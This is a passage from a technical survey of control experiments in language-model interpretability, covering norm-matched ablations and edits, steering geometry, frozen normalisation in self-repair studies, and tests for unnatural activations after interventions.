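| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.234 → 0.239 | 0.546 → 0.668 | 0.639 → 0.666 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

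The slope remained positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks but only 2 of 8 with parallel blocks, if Pythia's 0.018 counts as zero. Larger updates to later layers therefore can't explain the whole pattern in the sequential models.

The negative slopes are harder to interpret. According to Billa, contrastive objectives give the early layers of these models almost no gradient, so equal-step has to magnify tiny updates that consist mostly of noise. If the optimiser's update is 0.001% of a layer's norm, the control multiplies it by 100. The early layers then change a great deal because of this rescaling, which standard training doesn't do. A negative slope in these cases therefore doesn't prove that update size produced the original positive slope.

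The difference between block types also depends on scale. Billa applied equal-step to two larger models trained to predict the next token. OPT-1.3B, with sequential blocks, had a slope of 0.099, and Pythia-1.4B, with parallel blocks, had a slope of 0.265. He describes the gap as narrowing, but it also reversed direction, since OPT had the steeper slope among the smaller models. These results rule out a fixed rule about block types, but one run per model is too few to establish a new one.

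The standard and equal-step runs also differed in other ways. Standard training gave earlier layers a lower learning rate, which would by itself steepen the slope, although the slope was also positive in runs with a uniform learning rate. BERT trained for three passes through the data under the standard method and one under equal-step. All the runs used AdamW, which normalises its updates and so should already have removed much of the difference in raw gradient size between layers.

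### What equal weight updates leave unequal

Equal weight updates don't produce equal changes in activations. Suppose a unit has two inputs, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Raising the weight on the first by 0.1 adds a component with a standard deviation of 1 to the unit's activation, while raising the weight on the second by 0.1 adds a component with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Billa acknowledges this limitation and suggests weighting each update by its Fisher information, which measures how strongly a weight affects the network's output probabilities. This would make the updates' effects more equal, but it needs much more computation.

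Changes also accumulate with depth. The activations at a late layer reflect the altered weights of every layer before it, so the Procrustes distance could rise towards the output even if fine-tuning changed each layer's computation equally. A researcher could check this by putting one fine-tuned layer at a time into the original network and measuring how much that layer's output changes for the same input.

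A layer with consistent gradients can also end up much further from its starting point than one with noisy gradients, even when every step has the same relative size. The runs on the larger models took 15,625 steps, each 0.001 of the layer's norm. If a layer's steps pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel and move the layer by about √15,625 × 0.001, or 12.5% of its norm. If they all pointed the same way, they would move it 125 times as far.

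### Random edits of the same size

When an intervention is a single weight edit, a researcher can compare it with random edits of the same norm. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to edit a small mathematical language model so that its solutions to differential equations scored higher on BLEU. BLEU measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference answer, not whether the answer is correct.

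In one run, the agent changed 98,304 weights, which formed 64 columns across two layers. Each column determines what one unit adds to the residual stream. The researchers compared the edit with random changes to the same 64 columns and to other columns in the same layers. They also multiplied the agent's edit by several factors. The table gives results for 50 second-order equations and 50 equations with polynomial right-hand sides.

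| Edit | BLEU, second-order | BLEU, polynomial | Correct, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.363 | 88% |
| Other columns, random direction (three versions) | 0.463–0.468 | 0.361–0.364 | 82–86% |
| Agent's columns, random direction | 0.457 | 0.359 | 90% |
| Agent's edit × 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.373 | 86% |
| Agent's edit | 0.590 | 0.589 | 80% |
| Agent's edit × 1.25 | 0.578 | 0.938 | 64% |
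| Agent's edit × 1.5 | 0.542 | 0.942 | 40% |

The gain in BLEU depended on the edit's direction. Random edits hardly changed the score, and the agent's edit scored higher than all of them even at half strength. The slight loss of correctness may not be specific to the agent's edit, which left 80% of the second-order solutions correct, only one problem fewer than the worst random edit. The agent's edit mainly made the model write formulas in the style of the reference answers.

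Even in the right direction, the edit's effect depended on its size. When Koltcov and colleagues scaled the edit, BLEU for the polynomial equations barely rose until the edit was near full strength and then jumped. The model always chose the most probable token, so its answer changed only when the edit made a different token the most probable. At 1.5 times the original size, most of the second-order solutions were wrong. They ran the random edits only at the original size, so it isn't clear whether any edit that large would have done the same damage.

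A matched edit can also reproduce only part of an effect. In a second task, the model labelled short texts with one of seven emotions. The agent's edit combined a general push towards the seven labels with a learned classifier that chose among them. It raised the share of valid labels from 39% to 100%, and accuracy from 8.4% to 40.8%. When random directions replaced the classifier, 97% of answers were still valid labels, but accuracy was only 16.9%, close to the 14% expected from guessing. The general push therefore explains the valid labels, while most of the accuracy depends on the classifier.

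### Norm-matched ablation

The same reasoning applies to changes in activations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, studied whether a language model uses the same internal features when it answers a question directly as when it writes out its reasoning first. They passed the activations from both runs through a sparse autoencoder and identified the latents active in both at the answer position. They then subtracted these latents' contribution from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

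Subtracting many latents might lower that probability just by removing a large part of the activation. Removing the same number of other latents is not a sufficient control, because the number doesn't determine the norm. If two latents contribute vectors of length 3 and 4, removing both subtracts a vector of length 7 when they point in the same direction, but only 5 when they are at right angles. As a control, Wang and colleagues therefore removed latents active only in the direct run, chosen so that the removed vector had a matching norm.

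Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared latents lowered the answer's probability, while the norm-matched control had an effect close to zero. Removing the same number of the most active latents had a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones.

The near-tie with the most active latents suggests that many of the shared latents were also very active. The latents outside the shared set may then be too weak to produce an equally large change, which the control requires. A study that uses norm-matched ablation should therefore report the norms it achieved as well as the matching rule.

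### Norm-matched grafts

A researcher can also insert activations from another network. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this with Pythia language models in *Copying Before Suppression*. The models read a sentence that mentions two people and then repeats one of the names, and have to continue with the other name. Fully trained models do this well, but early in training they prefer the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin measured the preference as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference fell as low as −0.753 in the 160-million-parameter model and −0.702 in the 410-million-parameter one.

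In each trained model, they identified an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) that suppresses the repeated name. They inserted this head's output from the trained model at the same place in the early model. As a control, they did the same with the head whose output was closest in norm to the first head's.

| Model | Change from the suppressing head | Change from the norm-matched head |
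|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.583 | +0.013 |
| Pythia 410M | +0.752 | −0.351 |

An output of similar size from another head didn't help, so the content of the suppressing head's output must have mattered. Amplifying the early head's own output was also ineffective, so the early head was not a weak version of the trained one. In the 160-million-parameter model, making that output 16 times larger raised the logit difference only from −0.753 to −0.535.

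The control matches the norm of the inserted output but not the norm of the change, which is the difference between the inserted output and the output it replaces. Two heads can differ in the norm of this change even when their trained outputs are equally large. Using only one control head per model is another weakness, particularly as the control for the larger model had a substantial effect of its own.

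Another of their experiments shows why several controls are better than one. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the outputs of a set of heads that copied the repeated name with average outputs. They then did the same to 200 control sets, whose heads resembled the chosen ones in properties such as attention to names and strength of output. In the standard 160-million-parameter model, replacing the chosen set raised the logit difference by 1.092, and replacing a control set raised it by at most 0.056. In a separately trained model of the same size, the increase was 0.319 for the chosen set and 0.316 for the best control set. With a single, weaker control, the second result would have looked much more specific to the chosen heads than it was.

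### When the control reproduces the effect

Sometimes a norm-matched control works about as well as the original intervention. In the early 160-million-parameter model, Dahiya and Blondin took the activations at the second mention of the repeated name and replaced them with activations from a sentence that had a different name there. This raised the logit difference by 0.953, while random vectors with the same norm as the original activations raised it by 0.920. The new name therefore contributed almost nothing, and the improvement came from removing what the model had stored at that position.

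A change of that size doesn't always help. Random replacement raised the logit difference by 2.152 at the first mention of the repeated name but lowered it by 3.536 at the correct name. In the fully trained model, the same replacement at the second mention of the repeated name lowered the difference by 4.126. The effect depended on the original activation's role and wasn't determined by the new activation's norm.

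The two replacements also changed the activation by different amounts, even though the random vectors matched the norm of the result. A random vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions is almost at right angles to the activation it replaces, so if both have norm r, the distance between them is about 1.41r. An activation from a similar sentence is probably much closer. With the same norm and a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, it would be about 0.45r away.

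### When size alone has an effect

Size-matched controls are necessary because changing only the size of activations can alter what a network does. In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) trained interventions that multiply activations in GPT-2 models by one number at each chosen layer and token position. On two simple tasks, these interventions switched the model between a right and a wrong answer about as effectively as adding a learned vector at each position. For one prompt in the largest model, scaling used 912 learned numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for adding vectors.

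Some of the learned scaling factors could reverse an activation's direction, not just change its size. Even positive factors can change the residual stream's direction when they scale only one layer's output.

Stoehr and colleagues trained the added vectors several times. The vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the positions at which they changed the activation's norm were more consistent. Part of a steering vector's effect may therefore come from an unintended change in norm.

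### Separating angle from norm in steering

Adding a steering vector usually changes both the direction and the norm of an activation. Suppose an activation has norm 10 and the steering vector has norm 5, at right angles to it. The new norm is

√(10² + 5²) = 11.2

and the activation turns by 26.6°, the angle whose tangent is 5/10. If the same vector acts on an activation of norm 20, the norm rises only to 20.6 and the angle is 14°. A fixed steering vector therefore steers some tokens much more than others.

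To keep the change of direction and remove the change of norm, a researcher rescales the result:

y = ‖x‖ (x + αs) / ‖x + αs‖

Here x is the original activation, s is a steering direction of length 1, and α is the strength. In the example, x + αs is (10, 5) and y is (8.94, 4.47). Both have an angle of 26.6°, but y has norm 10. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of the larger norm.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, made this comparison in seven language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They steered towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic text, using the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples of each property as the direction. They also trained probes to recognise these properties. Probes given activations scaled to length 1 did almost as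 well as probes given the raw activations, while probes given only the norm performed close to chance. The information about each property was therefore mostly in the activations' direction.

To control the angle exactly, Aparin and Gaintseva set the cosine between each steered activation and s to a target value γ:

y = β ‖x‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here v is the direction of the part of x perpendicular to s, and β sets the new norm, with β = 1 leaving it unchanged. They compared this with adding just enough of s to each activation to reach the same γ, which lets the norm grow. The table applies these formulas to an activation that starts perpendicular to s.

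| Target γ | Angle turned | Norm after adding s, relative to before | Size of the part along v if the norm is preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 1.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 1.40 | 0.71 |

At small angles, preserving the norm and adding s give nearly identical results. At γ = 0.7, preserving the norm shrinks everything in the activation except the steering direction to 71% of its original size. In the experiments, preserving the norm at high γ often raised perplexity sharply and reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test, while adding s did less damage.

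Varying β alone isolates the contribution of the norm. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steering tasks changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. A β of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every data split at this γ, but it was the largest value tested, so the best value could be higher.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a larger norm leaves more room for information other than the steered property. But these models all use RMSNorm, which cancels β before the next layer processes the stream. A larger norm can therefore help only by changing the relative size of the steered stream and what later layers add to it. Later layers may respond badly to strongly steered activations, in which case a larger norm would help by making their additions relatively smaller.

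In another comparison, restoring the original norm after adding the same vector to every token made little difference. Norm seems to matter most when the intervention forces every token to the same large angle, but the experiments don't establish why. They also used only one layer in each model.

### Choosing random directions

The usual size-matched control for steering is a random vector with the same norm as the steering vector. This control is often too weak, because activations tend to vary along relatively few directions. Suppose a layer has 768 units but nearly all the variance of its activations lies in 20 directions. On average, a random vector has 20/768, or 2.6%, of its squared norm in those directions. If its norm is 5, its component in those directions has a norm of about 0.8.

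By contrast, a steering vector computed from differences between activations lies mostly within the 20 directions. If later layers respond mainly to the directions that activations normally use, the steering vector will have more effect than the random one even if it is unrelated to the intended property. The comparison would only show that a push of 5 along those directions has more effect than a push of 0.8.

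A covariance-matched control corrects for this by drawing random directions that follow the spread of the activations. A simple way to produce one is to subtract the mean from each activation, multiply each by its own random number, add them up and rescale the sum to the norm of the steering vector:

d = g₁(x₁ − μ) + … + gₙ(xₙ − μ)

The random numbers g are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. Directions with more variance contribute more to the control vector's length, so in the example nearly all of that length lies within the 20 directions. When the steering vector is a difference between two averages, shuffling the examples' labels and recomputing the difference produces a similar control. The shuffled vector usually has to be scaled up to the steering vector's length, because the averages of two random groups tend to be close together.

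Ablation needs a similar correction. A random direction in a layer of 768 units carries, on average, only 1/768 of the variance, so removing it may take away much less than removing the direction under study. Billa used energy-matched random erasures as a control when he removed directions associated with negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT-base. At layer 11, removing the negation direction reduced the distances between paired sentences that differed in negation by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the control. This supports the choice of direction, but it doesn't show that BERT used the direction, because the method was designed to remove the separation being measured.

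Covariance-matched controls can also be too strong, because they may overlap with the steering direction. If a layer's variance is spread equally over 20 directions, and the steering direction is one of them, its average squared cosine with a covariance-matched vector is 1/20. If two directions dominate instead, the average is 1/2, and many of the controls will themselves steer towards or away from the intended property. A researcher can remove the component along the steering direction from each control, restore the control's norm, and compare the steering effect with the effects of many such controls. With two dominant directions, however, the adjusted controls all point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, so drawing more of them adds little information.

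## Freezing normalisation to isolate rescaling

A transformer's normalisation layers can change the effects of two interventions even when the interventions have the same size. If an ablation removes one component's output, the vector entering the next LayerNorm or RMSNorm usually gets shorter. The layer then divides by a smaller number, so everything the ablation left in place comes out larger. This can look as if other components had compensated for the loss, even if none of them changed its output.

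### The amplification factor

Let r be the residual stream at one token. It is the sum of a, the output of the component to be ablated, and b, the output of everything else. RMSNorm divides r by ‖r‖/√p, where p is the number of units. Leaving aside the learned gain, b contributes √p b/‖r‖ to the normalised vector before the ablation and √p b/‖b‖ after it. The ratio of the two is

amplification of b = ‖r‖ / ‖b‖

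Suppose r = a + b, where a and b are orthogonal, r has norm 10 and a has norm 8. Then b has norm √(100 − 64) = 6, and ablating a makes b's contribution to the normalised vector 10/6, or about 1.67, times larger. The normalised vector is as long as before, although the ablation removed 64% of the stream's squared norm. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean over the units, so the same formula applies to the centred vectors.

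The factor also depends on the angle between a and b. Removing a component of norm 2 from a stream of norm 10 amplifies the rest by a factor of 1.25 if the component points the same way as the rest, because the rest has norm 8. If the component is at right angles to the rest, the factor is only 1.02. If it points the opposite way, the rest has norm 12, and the ablation weakens it by a factor of 0.83.

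### How amplification can look like repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified this effect while studying self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for an ablated one. They started from an attention head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changes, ablating the head should change the logit by exactly the change in this direct effect. They define self-repair as the difference between the two:

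self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

For a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation layer, they derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the layer's divisor before the ablation and S′ its divisor afterwards. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The measured self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct effect, and all of it comes from the smaller divisor.

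If the head contributes only 0.1 to the logit, removing it raises the logit by about 0.1, so the prediction seems to improve even though the head was helpful. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they set the output of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero. That model's last attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel, so only the final normalisation could have responded to the ablation.

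A smaller final divisor scales up all the remaining contributions to the logits by the same factor, as lowering the temperature would. This makes the model more confident but can't change which token those contributions favour.

The effect depends on how the researcher ablates the head. Rushing and Nanda tested another Pythia-160M head on a million tokens and examined the 2% on which its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 100% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from unrelated text. They suggest that a head's output tends to align with the rest of the stream when both favour the correct token. Removing the output would then shorten the stream, and an unrelated replacement would rarely restore the length.

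### How much of self-repair is rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm restores about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect. They subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and feed-forward layers from the total self-repair, and attributed the remainder to the final normalisation. They then divided this remainder by the ablated head's direct effect on each token, limited the result to between 0 and 100%, and averaged over tokens.

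They describe the figure as directional rather than precise, for good reason. The limits prevent tokens with a tiny direct effect from producing extreme percentages, but they also make the average ambiguous. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling restored about 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it exceeded the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and did nothing on the rest.

The paper also uses the 30% figure inconsistently, sometimes as a share of the direct effect and sometimes as a share of self-repair. If self-repair restores half of a head's direct effect, for example, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the self-repair.

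The estimate covers only the final normalisation layer. Earlier normalisation layers also amplify what remains of the stream, which can change the outputs of later heads. The calculation attributes those changes to the heads rather than to rescaling.

Some self-repair involves real changes in other components. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output but cancel less once the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. Freezing normalisation should leave this repair in place.

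### The control, step by step

The control keeps the divisor at its original value while the rest of the network responds to the intervention as usual:

1. Run the intact network and record the divisor of every normalisation layer at every token. With LayerNorm, record the mean as well.
2. Run the intact network again with the recorded values in place of fresh ones, and check that the output is the same.
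3. Run the altered network normally on the same inputs.
4. Run the altered network with the recorded values.
5. Compare the effect of the intervention in steps 3 and 4.

For an altered input x′, the two versions of LayerNorm are

ordinary: γ (x′ − μ′) / S′ + β

frozen: γ (x′ − μ) / S + β

where μ and S come from the intact run. A frozen layer works like BatchNorm at test time, except that it has separate stored values for each token, so any shrinkage passes through it. In the example with norms of 10 and 6, b keeps exactly the size it had in the intact network.

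If an apparent compensation disappears in the frozen run, rescaling was necessary for it. If it remains, other components must have changed their outputs. Later layers receive different inputs in the two runs and may respond differently, so the difference between the runs does not isolate rescaling's contribution.

A researcher can also freeze only the divisor and let LayerNorm recompute the mean. This is probably the better test of rescaling, because subtracting the mean doesn't amplify anything. Freezing the mean would also let a shift common to all units reach later layers, when LayerNorm would normally remove it.

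*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) applies freezing normalisation to gradients, which researchers use to estimate the effects of many ablations at once. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of a component on the divisor: enlarging one component enlarges the divisor, which shrinks all the others. If a component points in exactly the same direction as the whole stream, this shrinkage cancels the direct effect of enlarging it, so its estimated importance is zero however large it is. Treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient removes this cancellation.

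### Testing a search for backup heads

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used frozen normalisation to check a method for finding backup heads, which do little until another head fails. They worked with GPT-2 small on the same two-name task as Dahiya and Blondin. Earlier research had identified three primary heads that supply the correct name and eight backups. Removing the primary heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits.

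Gong and colleagues ablate each remaining head twice, once with the primary heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect on the output grows. Removing the primary heads may amplify every other head's output, and this rescaling could distort the ranking. They therefore repeated the test with recorded normalisation values. Replaying these values in the intact model reproduced its logits to within 0.001.

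The detection score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Normalisation | Detection score | Average growth, backups | Average growth, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.941 | 0.076 | −0.001 |
| Divisor frozen | 0.983 | 0.062 | −0.030 |
| Divisor and mean frozen | 0.978 | not reported | not reported |

With the normalisation divisor frozen, the backup heads kept about 81% of their growth, so rescaling did not create the signal. Freezing lowered average growth by 0.014 for the backups and by 0.029 for the other heads. Rescaling had been raising the scores of heads that weren't backups, and removing it made the backups stand out more.

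Other measurements support the conclusion that the backups really took over. Removing the primary heads raised the backups' combined direct contribution to the correct name's lead from 0.57 to 1.68. If the primary heads' outputs were at right angles to the rest of the stream, they would have had to account for almost 90% of its squared norm for the final normalisation alone to produce this increase. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads went from −0.77 to +0.39, a change of sign that rescaling by a positive factor cannot produce. Holding the backups' outputs at their original values after removing the primary heads reduced the lead by another 0.57 logits.

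Gong and colleagues ablated heads in their main experiments by setting their outputs to zero, which was the method that changed the divisor most often in Rushing and Nanda's test. When they used average outputs instead, the detection score rose from 0.941 to 0.974 without any freezing. This fits the idea that rescaling had been adding noise, although the two kinds of ablation differ in other ways. The result comes from a single task in one small model, with only eight heads to find.

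### Deleting massive activations

Rescaling can be far larger when an intervention removes the biggest entries in the stream. In XLNet's last layer, one unit has an average activation of 180. If a normalisation layer followed, deleting that unit would amplify the others by a factor of about 8.5.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied language models that combine standard attention layers with recurrent layers that need less computation. At certain tokens, often the first, a few activation entries grow to many times the typical size just before each standard attention layer. Su and colleagues set the first token's four largest entries to zero at each of these points and tested the models on four tasks that require finding information in a text.

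The drop in accuracy could mean that the models need these entries, or that suddenly amplifying all the other entries disrupts the models. To separate the two explanations, Su and colleagues repeated the deletion with the divisor frozen. The table gives accuracy in percent for models with about 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

| Task | 340M: normal | 340M: deleted | 340M: deleted, divisor frozen | 1.3B: normal | 1.3B: deleted | 1.3B: deleted, divisor frozen |
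|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | 38.28 | 2.34 | 7.03 | 64.84 | 16.41 | 10.94 |
| SWDE | 30.47 | 2.34 | 29.69 | 53.12 | 41.41 | 19.53 |
| SQuAD | 27.34 | 10.16 | 14.84 | 43.75 | 46.09 | 37.50 |
| NQ | 19.53 | 3.12 | 9.38 | 26.56 | 11.72 | 21.09 |
| Average | 28.91 | 4.49 | 15.23 | 47.07 | 28.91 | 22.27 |

In the smaller model, freezing the divisor recovered 44% of the lost accuracy, including nearly all of the accuracy lost on SWDE. In the larger model, it made the average loss about a third bigger, although accuracy on NQ improved. Rescaling changes the effect of the deletion but does not account for the whole loss in either model. The scores for single tasks are noisy because each is based on only 128 prompts.

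Su and colleagues don't explain why the two models differ. Ordinary normalisation greatly amplifies the entries that survive the deletion before they enter the attention layer. With the frozen divisor, those entries keep their usual size, but the vector is much shorter than normal. Either change could disrupt the layer, and the two models may differ in how sensitive they are to each.

Deleting four random entries left accuracy almost unchanged, but those entries were much smaller than the four originally deleted. Su and colleagues looked for a size-matched control, meaning four other entries in the same vector whose combined norm was within 5% of that of the original four, but never found one. Even the four largest alternatives typically had only 7% of that norm in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one.

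Their version of the control also differs from replaying an intact run. At each deletion, they used the divisor the altered network had computed just before that deletion and let all later computation run normally. The frozen scores therefore exclude only the immediate amplification, and later normalisation layers could still rescale the stream.

### What a frozen divisor can't show

Ordinary RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before applying the gain. With the divisor frozen, the vector in the first example has only 0.6 of that length, and the next layer may never have received such an input during training. In an attention layer, the score between two tokens is a dot product of vectors computed from each. If both tokens' inputs shrink to 0.6 of their length, and there are no biases, the score falls to 36% of its original value and attention spreads more evenly over the text. Some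 of the damage in a frozen run may therefore come from the freezing itself.

Such a mismatch can be severe. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that replacing GPT-2's divisors with a constant average in all layers at once broke the model beyond repair, even though most tokens' divisors vary little. The loss stayed far above 20 or stopped being a valid number, whereas assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of about 10.8. Gradually freezing the layers' divisors while fine-tuning brought the loss back to roughly its original value. One likely cause of the failure is the first token of a text, whose divisor differs greatly from the rest. Replaying each token's own divisor avoids this problem, so the intact model should pass the check in step 2.

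Freezing LayerNorm or RMSNorm leaves another source of apparent compensation in place. Attention weights always add up to 1, so when an ablation removes one token's attention score, the other tokens receive more weight. Edin and colleagues give an example in which three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing either of the first two scores moves its weight to the other token and leaves the output at 1, so each token seems unimportant unless the researcher removes both scores together.

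The frozen run helps explain an effect, but the normalisation layers will rescale as usual when the altered model is in use, so predictions of its behaviour should come from the ordinary run. Replay works only while both networks process the same text, because each recorded divisor belongs to a particular token in a particular context. Once the altered model generates a different word, the intact run has no matching values for what follows. To avoid this, a researcher can feed both networks the same fixed text, or freeze the divisor only at the point of the intervention, as Su and colleagues did.

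## Checking for activations the network never normally produces

Two other shifts can be mistaken for representational change. If a researcher compared the networks on different inputs, the data could account for the difference. The intervention may also have moved activations outside the range that later layers, probes or sparse autoencoders were trained on, in which case we can learn little from their responses about how the network normally works.

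### Comparing networks on the same inputs

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 on French text and −1 on English text, both before and after fine-tuning. Its variance is 1 on a sample that is half French, but 0.36 on a sample that is 90% French. A researcher who ran the original network on the first sample and the fine-tuned copy on the second would get a variance ratio of 0.36. The researcher might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning shrank the activations to 60% of their original size, when only the mix of languages changed.

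Both networks should therefore read the same inputs in the same format. If the networks are language models and each has generated its own text, a researcher can save both texts and run each one through both networks. The researcher can then measure the effect of the intervention by comparing the two networks on the same text, and the effect of the inputs by comparing the two texts within the same network.

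A result measured on one set of inputs may not hold for others. Choosing the units that changed most on that set also exaggerates the change, because some will rank highest by chance. Repeating the measurement on a second set addresses both problems. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the components that matter for a task on 1,000 examples, then used 200 others to measure the effect of removing them.

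Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched seven language models for units that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they split the sentence pairs into two halves and selected the 1% of units with the clearest difference in each half. Averaged across the models, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same in both halves, depending on the phenomenon. When they instead gave grammatical sentences random labels, the overlap was about 1%.

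They then repeated the selection on three other collections of sentences, and the selected units again overlapped with the original units more than expected by chance. One collection had only 40 sentence pairs, and the units selected from its two halves overlapped less with each other than the units selected from the whole collection did with the original units. A failed replication on a small input set may therefore reflect only noise.

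### Measuring departure from the natural range

Natural activations are those that the unaltered network produces on its normal inputs. Two samples of them never match exactly, so every check for off-distribution activations needs a baseline. The researcher splits the natural activations in two, measures how far one half is from the other, and checks whether the altered activations are further than that from the natural ones.

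The simplest check compares histograms of the activations' norms and of each unit's variance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar check for steering, patching and added noise in the language model Gemma 3. The norm after an intervention was 0.91 to 1.10 times the norm before it, which is within the range of 0.90 to 1.11 that covers the middle 90% of ratios between pairs of natural activations. The cosine with the original activation always exceeded 0.99, but this is weaker evidence because the natural range began at 0.997. The activations moved by similar amounts at several token positions, but the intervention affected the answer at only one of them. This is stronger evidence, because general disruption would probably have affected the answer at the other positions too.

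Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation a is from the natural mean μ, relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction:

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the natural activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, flags a component when D is above 2. If the activations are normally distributed, this threshold flags about 5% of natural activations for a single unit but about 95% for a component with ten units. In a layer of 768 units, a typical natural activation has a D of about 28. It is safer to set the threshold at a percentile of the distances measured on held-out natural activations.

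The check also needs a lower threshold on D to detect shrinkage. Halving every activation's deviation from the mean would reduce D in that layer from about 28 to 14. Almost no natural activation is that close to the mean, but a check that flags only large distances would miss the change.

Earth mover's distance compares two whole samples. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one sample must travel to coincide with the points of the other:

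EMD = minimum over all pairings of (1/N) Σ ‖hᵢ − ĥ₍ᵢ₎‖

where ĥ₍ᵢ₎ is the altered activation paired with the natural activation hᵢ. This measure can also miss shrinkage when the samples are small and the layer is large. With 768 independent units of variance 1, two natural activations are typically about 39 apart. If one of them shrinks halfway to the mean, they are only about 31 apart. The shrunken sample can therefore be closer to a natural sample than a second natural sample is.

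A researcher can also train a classifier to tell altered activations from natural ones and test it on inputs it has not seen. Accuracy near 50% means this classifier found no difference. As a baseline, the same classifier should be unable to separate two natural samples. A linear classifier can't detect uniform shrinkage around the mean, because one cloud of points lies inside the other and no plane separates them. Adding the norm as an input lets it detect the shrinkage. Near-perfect accuracy may reflect only a small difference, since a single unit fixed at zero is enough to identify the altered activations.

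### Why patching creates unnatural combinations

Activation patching replaces part of the activation for one input with the matching part from another. Both parts are natural, but the combination may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a layer of two units. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius r. Relative to the centre of the disc, one activation is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

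√(r² + r²) = 1.41 r

The patched activation is therefore outside the disc. The same problem affects every convex shape except a box aligned with the units' axes, because the coordinates can vary independently only in such a box. The proof shows only that some patches must leave the natural range. If both activations are drawn uniformly from the disc, about 9% of patches land outside it.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested three methods:

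- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces each activation with its own reconstruction of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions carry a chosen variable, then swaps the activation's component along those directions between two inputs.

All three methods produced activations whose earth mover's distance from the natural activations exceeded the natural baseline, even though such methods often produce the intended answer very reliably. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because some departures don't affect the claim an experiment is meant to support.

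### Harmless and harmful divergence

A departure is harmless to a later computation that ignores it. If the next layer multiplies its input h by weights W, and v is a direction for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh

The layer's output is the same however large v is. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a component, a patch that keeps the sign can give that component a value that never occurs alongside the rest of the activation, and the output will not change.

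Whether divergence is harmless depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the final output would be harmless to a claim about the network's answers. But it may still alter the layers in between, which would weaken a claim about how those layers normally work.

Harmful divergence can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the outputs of three ReLU units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Their patch adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to activations from class B.

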